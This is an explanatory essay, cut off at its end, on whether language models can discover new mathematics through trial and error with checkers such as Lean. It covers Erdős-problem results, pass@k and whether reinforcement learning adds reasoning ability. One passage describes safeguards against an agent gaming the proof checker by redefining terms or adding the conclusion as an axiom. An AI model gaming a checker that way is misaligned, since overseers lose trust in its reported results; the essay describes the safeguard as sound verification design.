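# Whether large language models can discover new knowledge through trial and error, search and the design of goals

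## What counts as a discovery by a language model?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict text. Most people use these models to write, program and look things up, but since about 2023 researchers have also used them to look for things nobody knew, such as proofs of open conjectures, faster algorithms and new molecules. The usual method is trial and error. The model writes a proposed answer, called a candidate, an evaluator tests or scores it, and the result helps decide what to try next. The evaluator can be a computer program, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a person.

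People disagree about whether this process can produce new knowledge. Some doubt that it can, because a model learns from text that people have already written. Others point to results that appear in no earlier publication. The disagreement is partly about the facts, but much of it is about what "discovery" means.

### How the systems work

Training starts with a very large body of text. The network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes this as the standard objective for pretraining, the first stage of training.

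To write, the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, then, in the notation of *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025),

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

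A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. It therefore makes sense to ask the question a thousand times and test every answer.

Modern models usually go through three stages of training, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a second network that has learned human preferences, or from a simple rule that compares the model's output with a known answer (*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, 2025). In one basic recipe, the Self-Taught Reasoner, the model answers a batch of questions, developers discard the answers that earned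 no reward and train the model on the rest, and the process repeats. Unlike pretraining, which favours agreement with what people wrote, a checkable reward favours any output that passes the check, including reasoning that no person has written down.

An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools and seeing the results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a typical agent they built to test models on unsolved mathematics. It has a command line, a text editor, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, and can hand parts of the job to subagents. It works on a problem until it succeeds, spends $300 or uses up 72 hours.

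The evaluator in that test is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that every step has to follow from definitions and earlier theorems, down to the axioms. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom still took precautions against cheating, because an agent could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Their checker requires the exact original statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof from scratch with the kernel.

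### Four tests

A result counts as a discovery by a language model if people did not know it before, it is correct, its substance did not come from the prompt or the training data, and it matters to someone. Correctness is the only one of these criteria that is ever easy to check. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof in moments, but experts have to judge novelty and significance, as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out.

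**Was it unknown?** Checking this requires a literature search, which can never be complete. The best evidence on how such searches fail comes from the Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an agent on the 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether the solutions already existed. As they searched, their count of new solutions by the agent alone fell from nine to five. They found the answer to one problem in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved it.

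On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By January 4, Barreto and a friend had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one, which is about the best evidence of novelty available.

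**Is it correct?** Lean can establish with near certainty that a statement has a proof but, according to its official reference, it can't confirm that the statement is the one intended. Mismatches between the two are common in practice. Of the 200 answers that Feng and colleagues could definitely grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid solutions to a misreading, often a trivial one, and a proof checker working from the same misreading would have accepted them all.

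Where no formal proof exists, people have to read the argument, and models produce arguments far faster than people can read them. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge using problems they had solved but not yet published. One of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will offer a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it.

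**Where did it come from?** This is the hardest of the four questions to check, because training data is vast and developers rarely publish it. Investigators can check whether a model finished training before a problem was solved. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the FrontierMath tests, notes that its 68 Erdős problems were all open in August 2026 and that every model it had evaluated by late October finished training before anyone solved any of them. Unpublished questions also help, though they can leak. A partial proof of one First Proof problem was in an archived copy of its contributor's website. Investigators can also read the log of a model's reasoning, as Feng and colleagues did, but they can't tell from it what the model absorbed in training, so they may miss what Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces that material.

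*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) shows how convincingly a language model can appear to make a discovery. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain error-correcting code on an n-vertex graph needs, a question they had been curious about for years. The model gave several broken arguments and an invented citation, and then, when they challenged it, an elegant proof that the number is at least n/2, rounded down. They completed the solution themselves and were delighted, but then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same bound nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the part GPT-5 had proved. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper.

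This test should not be too strict, because human proofs also use known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum that runs from copying a solution to recombining known techniques in a way that would pass as ordinary research. The reasonable question is whether the decisive step already existed.

**Does it matter?** Only people in the field can judge whether a result matters, and they disagree. Bloom chose the 68 FrontierMath problems for their interest, and he and Adamczewski call that choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". A problem's age is a poor guide to its importance. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao cautions that many of the easier Erdős problems never got serious study, so one may have stayed open for fifty years only because nobody tried it. Feng and colleagues' experts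 thought that none of the agent's five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. All five still pass this test, because it requires only that a result matter to someone, and a stricter test would disqualify much of what human researchers publish.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

The best-known false alarm began in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and the model found a published solution on the first try. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then ran the same search on every problem marked open. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others.

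Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing references that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

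By the four tests, the ten solutions were correct and mattered a little, because they corrected the database. They failed on novelty because mathematicians had already published them, some decades earlier, and on origin because the model found them by searching the internet, as instructed.

Yet the search itself was impressive. Bubeck and colleagues, whose paper includes Sawhney and Sellke's own account, report that the answer to problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For problem 750 the model found a partial result about a slightly different question and added the short step that connected the two. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote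 that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet", which understates what the search involved.

### Finding, rediscovering, discovering

Finding, rediscovering and discovering a result are easy to confuse. A model *finds* a result when it locates it in the literature, as in October 2025. It *rediscovers* a result when it produces something already known, whether or not the model had seen it before. It *discovers* a result when all four tests are met. Of the 13 good answers from the DeepMind run, five were finds, three were apparent rediscoveries and five were, as far as the team could tell, new.

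Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, made a similar distinction long before language models. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The thought is new to her, but Shakespeare had it first. Boden calls novelty psychological when an idea is new to the person who has it and historical when no one has had the idea before. She argues that anyone who wants to know how new ideas arise should study the psychological kind.

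Rediscoveries add nothing to what people know, but they are useful evidence about a model for the same reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be while the function's values still trace a convex curve on the way down. The first version guaranteed this for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and a later version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. In about 17 minutes the model proved a limit of 1.5/L, with a proof quite different from the later version's. Bubeck checked that it had not searched the web.

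### Three kinds of creativity

Discoveries also differ in how far they depart from what came before. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- **Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- **Exploration** moves through a "conceptual space", meaning an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, to see what is there. A chemist who works out a new molecule that existing theory allows is exploring.
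- **Transformation** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. While chemists assumed that carbon atoms form strings, benzene could not be a ring. August Kekulé dropped the assumption, and a whole field of chemistry opened up.

Boden thinks that the vast majority of what professional scientists do is exploration, although transformation is more celebrated. Boden also admits that the boundary between the two is soft, since any change of rule, however small, makes something new possible. Alan Bundy, replying to Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) on the National Humanities Center's website, went further and argued that changing a space is the same as exploring a higher space of possible rules. Bundy added that with computers, a human programmer has usually done the hard part by building that higher space.

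Gangloff (2026) raises a version of that worry in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, arguing that if today's models only recombine and search, they cannot invent a new kind of mathematical object, however long they run. Gangloff acknowledges that this premise is unproven. Even if it is true, it rules out only some discoveries. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 by applying tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, which looks like combination in Boden's sense.

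### Three claims

"Language models can make discoveries" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that discovery is **possible in principle**. A single clear case is enough to establish it.

Another claim is that discovery is **affordable**, which depends on the failures as well as the successes. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves the success rate unknown. A second DeepMind team reported both. Its agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. If that is the price of each attempt, each success cost about forty times as much, not counting the hours that experts spend on wrong answers.

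The last is that discovery happens **without human direction**. Judging this requires knowing what people did along the way, and people use "autonomous" in different senses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) separates several kinds of autonomous discovery, including a system that pursues whatever it finds interesting and one that has to rebuild mathematics from its foundations alone. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) uses a weaker sense, in which the scientist sets the objective, prompts the system and supervises it. The human may still contribute a lot under this definition. Barreto and his friend, for example, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

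Sceptics in 2025 often failed to separate these claims. RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* is one of the more careful examples. It notes that no language model had yet produced a conceptual idea comparable to Kekulé's ring. It calls the words "novel" and "useful" fuzzy, and it expects that nobody will be able to tell afterwards how to divide credit between the model and the researcher. It therefore concludes that an indisputable demonstration is unlikely any time soon. But the lack of an idea like Kekulé's shows only what models had done by mid-2025, and the comparison requires the rarest of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The fuzzy words make importance hard to judge, but they do so just as much for human work. The question of credit concerns human direction. None of these points bears on whether discovery is possible, and the commentary hardly mentions cost.

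Olson's October 2025 column draws a bigger conclusion from Weil's post, that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was looking "ever fuzzier". But a careless announcement is good evidence of how a company checks its announcements and little evidence of what its model can do.

RAND's forecast proved wrong within a year. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof for acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The doubts about credit have held up better. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, one of Tao's complaints about such results is that the prompts remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much human insight guided the search.

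## How can a search find something nobody knows yet?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue, and neither can. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise the answer if they happened to find it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma in which people who already know something have no need to search for it, and people who don't know it can't recognise it when they find it.

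Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, reads Meno as claiming that we can neither propose the definitions Socrates wants nor recognise them. Both difficulties arise when a language model looks for a proof nobody has written, because the model has to propose the proof and someone or something has to recognise it.

### Simon's reply

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used Meno's paradox in the 1960s to argue that discovery depends on tacit knowledge, the things people know but can't put into words. On this view, a scientist who sees a good problem already has a vague sense of how its pieces will fit together, and that sense guides the search. Bradie argued in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that the paradox can be resolved without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, agreed in a 1976 reply in *Philosophy of Science* and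 explained what a searcher needs instead.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises Simon's reply that you can know what you are looking for and still have something to find. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a padlock can still recognise the right one, because the lock will open. A searcher needs a way to produce candidates and a way to test them, and neither requires already having the answer.

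Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knew in 1976 whether it was true, but anyone could look for a counterexample by checking each even number in turn for two primes that add up to it. A search for a proof works the same way, with a proof checker such as Lean testing each attempt.

Simon also believed that people can, in principle, write down the information that guides a search through a very large space, such as rules of thumb. Chuma and colleagues think later systems have confirmed the claim about generators and tests but not this one. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a neural network estimates which steps are worth trying, and nobody can state how it does this as a set of rules. So Polanyi may have been right that good searchers rely on something they can't articulate.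 But this concerns how a search finds a solution quickly, and Simon's reply to Meno doesn't depend on it.

### Questions without a test

Simon's reply fails when nobody can state the test in advance. Meno's question about virtue is an example, because people who disagree about what virtue is will also disagree about which definition passes. New concepts raise the same difficulty. Chemists could partly test Kekulé's ring structure for benzene against existing measurements, but no one could have written a test beforehand for "an idea that will open up a new field of chemistry".

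Even in mathematics, the available test checks only correctness. A program that lists theorems and checks each one will produce true statements forever, nearly all of them worthless. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a paper on generating valuable mathematics by machine, describes a long line of mathematicians who thought creativity lay in selecting results rather than producing them. The British mathematician G. H. Hardy, for instance, considered chess problems genuine mathematics, but not important mathematics.

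The same paper offers an answer to Meno in which a searcher can reach the truth without recognising it. It draws on a theory of learning that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. In this theory, a learner hears one sentence after another from an unknown language and guesses the grammar after each. If the range of possible grammars is limited in the right way, the guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar and stay there, but the learner never gets a signal that this has happened. This answers Meno, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to announce a discovery, because nobody can tell when the search is over.

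### Trial and error as a theory of knowledge

Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), described science as guessing and then seriously trying to prove the guess wrong. He argued that no number of observations can establish a general law, because the next one may contradict it, but that a contrary result can refute it. Passing an experiment is therefore a weaker test than opening the padlock in Simon's example, because the theory may still fail a later experiment. An opened padlock is conclusive, and so is a proof that Lean accepts, provided it proves the intended statement.

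Popper thought there was a logic for testing ideas but not for coming up with them. According to Chuma and colleagues, Simon disagreed in 1973, arguing that some procedures for finding laws are better than others and that we can use a theory to tell which. The success of modern search systems supports Simon, because engineers have found ways to make good guesses more likely.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell applied trial and error to knowledge in general. In a 1960 paper in *Psychological Review*, Campbell argued that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", much as evolution does. Thinkers produce variations without knowing which will succeed, and they keep the ones that do. A blind search can be systematic rather than random. For example, someone can search a dark room in neat rows without knowing where the keys are.

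Experts rarely guess blindly. A plumber with a leaking pipe, for example, has a good idea of what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, answers this objection by arguing that such knowledge came from earlier trial and error, which left a memory of what succeeded and what failed.

That reply fits language models well. Their training text records much human trial and error, and reinforcement learning adds some of their own. Their proposals are therefore far from random, but they may still be blind. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, makes the question more precise by describing an idea with three quantities: how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. When a model writes out the proof of a famous theorem, all three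 are high. When it tries a familiar technique on an open problem, the idea may be likely, but nobody knows yet whether it will work.

A model's proposals are therefore partly blind, and its failures give some idea of how blind they are. Feng and colleagues graded the agent's answers to Erdős problems and found that most were wrong, although the agent had proposed all of them as solutions. Simonton also argues that the more creative an idea is, the less anyone could have foreseen its usefulness. If so, models will need the most attempts to find the ideas that people would value most.

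Gabora (2013) rejects Campbell's account of creativity altogether, arguing that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standard for judging the next, so no single standard applied to them all. This is a good objection for painting and for research in which people revise their goal as they go. It is weaker against a search with a fixed evaluator such as Lean, which applies the same rules to every attempt.

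### The argument in principle

The case that a language model can discover something by trial and error rests on three premises:

1. There is a test that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.
2. On each attempt, the model has some probability p, above zero, of producing a correct answer.
3. The budget allows enough attempts.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

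pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a probability p, greater than zero, of producing the answer, the probability of finding it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows. The average number of attempts needed is 1/p. An answer that comes up once in a thousand attempts therefore takes a thousand attempts on average, but a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about three thousand. The test identifies the answer when it comes up, even if nobody knew it beforehand.

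The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises. The premise about the test holds for formal proofs and many programming problems, but the test must be more accurate when correct answers are rarer. Suppose a correct answer turns up once in a billion attempts and the test wrongly accepts one candidate in a million. The search will then produce about a thousand false positives for every real discovery, and someone will have to sort through them.

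The premise about probability requires that a correct answer exists. A search for a proof of a false statement will run forever, which is one reason to look for a disproof at the same time. The premise also requires that the model can produce the answer. A standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can write any text that fits within its length limit. But training may make some answers so improbable that they never appear in practice.

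But a program that has learned nothing also meets these two premises. It can list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and test each one. If a correct answer exists, the program will reach it. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that one could prove a theorem this way without studying mathematics. However, the time required grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

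So we can conclude very little about language models from this argument alone. It does refute the common objection that a system trained only on existing text cannot, as a matter of logic, come up with anything new, because even a system trained on no text can do that, given a test and enough time. It is still uncertain whether a language model can do it with the time and computing power available.

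### What a better guess is worth

If a problem's only correct answer is a string of 40 characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are 64^40 possible strings, which is 2^240, or about 1.8 × 10^72. A computer testing a billion billion strings every second would need more than 10^46 years to try them all.

Suppose a model has learned enough about such answers to get each character right with probability 0.7, given that the earlier ones are right. It then gets all 40 characters right with probability 0.7^40, or about once in 1.6 million tries. If the probability per character is 0.9, it gets the whole answer right about once in 68 tries.

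| Chance of getting each character right | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 64 (random typing) | about 1.8 × 10^72 |
| 0.5 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 0.7 | about 1.6 million |
| 0.9 | about 68 |
| 0.99 | about 1.5 |

The model contributes the higher probability. At one cent per try, the search would cost about $16,000 at 0.7 and 68 cents at 0.9, so a modest improvement in a model can suddenly make a problem practical to solve. Longer answers require more tries. For an answer of 80 characters, the average rises to about 4,600 tries at 0.9 and 2.5 trillion at 0.7.

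Achille and Soatto express the value of learning in bits. In their theory, the logarithm of the greatest speed-up that training can provide equals the information that the training data and the solution share. In the example, the model that gets each character right with probability 0.7 cuts the search from 2^240 tries to about 2^21. Its training therefore supplied roughly 219 of the 240 bits needed to pick out the answer, and trial and error supplied the other 21.

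They also warn that a success shows little about what the model learned unless we know how much computation it took, because a system with unlimited computing power can solve any checkable problem by brute force, without insight. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing power. That is a sensible standard for claims of discovery too, although developers often don't publish the figures it requires.

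Real searches differ from the example in ways that mostly help the searcher. Many problems have more than one correct answer, such as different ways of writing the same proof, and the probabilities of all the correct answers add up. The searcher can also decide how long to let each attempt run. Achille and Soatto show that if an attempt of t steps succeeds with probability F(t), the expected total work is t/F(t), so the best time limit is the one that minimizes this ratio. For instance, if attempts of 10,000 tokens succeed 1 percent of the time, a success takes a million tokens on average, but if attempts of 100,000 tokens succeed 20 percent of the time, it takes 500,000.

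A test that gives partial credit shortens the search the most. If the evaluator reports how many of the 40 characters are correct, even a program that has learned nothing can change one character at a time and keep whatever raises the score. With at most 64 options for each position, it needs no more than about 2,560 tries, compared with 10^72 for blind guessing. A padlock gives no partial credit, and neither does a proof checker that only accepts or rejects a finished proof.

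### Levin's universal search

If trying every answer is hopeless, a search can try every method instead. The computer scientist Leonid Levin worked out how in 1973. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, explains the idea with two programs. If you don't know which will solve a problem faster, you can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would have taken alone.

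Universal search extends this to every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get an equal share of the computer's time, and the shorter ones get more. A program A that is l(A) bits long gets a fraction 2^−l(A) of the total. Whenever a program produces an output, the search tests it, and it stops at the first output that passes. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the result, the total time is at most

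2^l(A) × t(A)

Here A is any program that solves the problem, l(A) is its length in bits, and t(A) is the time needed to run it and check its answer. The searcher doesn't need to know in advance which program A is, or anything about the subject.

This is a remarkable guarantee, because the factor 2^l(A) depends only on the program, not on the size of the problem. But the factor is usually enormous. If the shortest program that solves a problem in one second is 20 bits long, universal search could take about 12 days. If it is 100 bits long, or about a dozen characters of text, the search could take 4 × 10^22 years. The method also needs a fast test. Hutter devised a variant that replaces the test with a search for formal proofs that a program is correct, but it also has huge constants and, as he says, doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

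Levin's method gives every program of a given length the same share of time, whatever happened on earlier problems. That share, 2^−l(A), works like a probability assigned to program A before the search begins, and experience can improve it. If P(A) is the improved probability, the bound becomes roughly t(A)/P(A), which is the earlier 1/p rule multiplied by the time each try takes. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a system inspired by universal search that solves one problem after another and reuses what it found earlier.

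Achille and Soatto prove a version of this for systems that, like language models, draw their steps at random. In their account, a trained model assigns high probabilities to useful methods because it has seen parts of them before. If training lets a model treat a 100-bit solution as if it were 20 bits long, the search takes 12 days instead of 4 × 10^22 years. The guarantee still applies only where a checker exists, a restriction they call "admittedly narrow".

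### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out a general advantage for any search method. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well after the same number of distinct tests, when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. On average, a method that climbs towards better scores does no better than one that heads for worse scores or one that picks at random.

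Suppose, for example, that there are three candidates and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible problems. You test the first candidate and it passes. That leaves four problems, and the second candidate passes in two of them and fails in the other two. The result doesn't help you choose what to try next, and this is true for any number of candidates, however many you have tested.

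The theorem holds because the average gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and in nearly all of them the scores follow no pattern. The problems people care about are a tiny and unusual selection, in which proofs reuse lemmas and working programs share routines. Wolpert and Macready show that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it faces. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research produced good methods for it because those methods fit the kinds of maps that researchers work on.

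They add that the search method has to reflect the problem's structure, or there is no reason to expect it to beat random search. Training provides that match for a language model. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a model from solving a new problem, as long as the answer has enough in common with what the model learned. The tools used to disprove the unit distance conjecture, for example, came from a subject with a large existing literature.

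The theorem does limit what we can conclude from a model's successes. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from a few sample problems, and a good record on Erdős problems is weak evidence about drug design. Any method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others. For example, a model that favours readable text will guess a password made of English words much sooner than random typing would, but random typing will probably be faster at finding a password that is a meaningless jumble of characters.

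## Can a model produce anything its training data did not contain?

A language model can in principle produce an answer its training data did not contain, since even a program that has learned nothing would eventually reach one by exhaustive search. The common objection that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples people have written or rearrange pieces of them, therefore fails as a point of logic. The serious objection concerns what models can produce in a realistic number of attempts.

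The objection is strongest when it covers training as well as sampling. Pretraining gives high probability to text that resembles what people wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that pass a test. Outputs that differ greatly from human text are mostly nonsense and fail, so nearly all the rewarded outputs resemble it. Each round of training therefore concentrates the model on part of what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer roughly this explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for experiments in which training narrowed the range of problems that models could solve. They argue that a model's prior knowledge makes the search feasible but also confines it.

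### New strings, new combinations and new concepts

The objection can mean that models never produce new strings, new combinations or new concepts, and each claim needs its own answer.

**New strings** are easy for a model to produce. If a model correctly adds two random 30-digit numbers, the sum almost certainly appears nowhere in its training data. The sum is not a discovery, though, because anyone could have worked it out by a known method.

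**New combinations** are harder to demonstrate, because developers rarely publish their training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they had generated themselves. The data showed made-up rules for rewriting strings of letters, always applied one at a time. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another might replace "bc" with "a". They then gave the model longer strings to reduce to a single letter and rewarded it only for ending at the right one. After about 5,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model increasingly combined rules correctly in one step, for example by replacing "bae" with "a". The pretraining data contained no such combined steps.

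They repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, simplify logic circuits. They wrote the circuits in invented symbols so that the model could not simply recall simplifications it already knew. The model learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is correct because "Y xor Y" is always false. It did so on 7 of the 9 test circuits where the researchers looked for this step, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it.

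Models can produce combinations they have not seen, and recombining known ideas is enough for some important results, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

Whether models can produce **new concepts** is still open. *OMEGA* (June 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left accuracy near zero in most settings on those of its maths problems that require a qualitatively new way of reasoning. Models have improved enormously since then, but their successes don't settle the matter, because a model can solve a very hard problem without forming a new concept. Most theories of machine discovery don't settle it either. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines discovery as a search guided by evidence and excludes cases where nobody can yet specify what to search through or what to aim for, although those cases often require new concepts.

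### Support

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token has a probability above zero. In this strict sense, a model's support contains every proof and every program short enough for it to write.

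Sampling settings can shrink the set of outputs a model can produce. Developers often discard the least likely tokens at each step to avoid gibberish. A common setting, which Yue and colleagues used, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. If the crucial step in a proof starts with a token outside that group, the model will never write that step, however many samples it generates.

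Even without such a cut-off, a solution with a probability of one in 10^50 will practically never appear. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore uses the term *effective* support for the solutions that a model produces often enough to appear within a feasible number of attempts. Which solutions qualify depends on the budget and the sampling settings as well as on the model.

Qu also points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Repeated failure therefore shows only that a model didn't solve a problem in the number of attempts it was given. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be about 1 in 340, because a model with that success rate would fail that many times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

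### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually measure a model's reach with pass@k, which for a single problem with a fixed success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a set of problems, they average it over the set. In practice nobody knows p, so they sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong.

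Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training a model solves the first 10 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from over 99 percent to 50 percent.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

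Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before reinforcement learning (base models) and after it (trained models) on maths, programming and questions about images. The maths models included Qwen2.5 in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts at each.

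They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of 51 programming problems, the trained model missed four that the base model solved but solved one that the base model missed.

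With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rare successes. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, it had given at least one valid argument for 24, which means guessing can't explain most of the result.

They conclude that reinforcement learning as then practised made good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise results at every k, but the new material came from the stronger model.

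These results are more encouraging for discovery than the conclusion suggests. The base model in the table solved 10 percent of the problems in one attempt and 69 percent within 256 attempts. A system with a reliable evaluator can take full advantage of the extra attempts, because it needs only one correct answer and can discard the rest. The experiments also used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, and Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

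### Longer training

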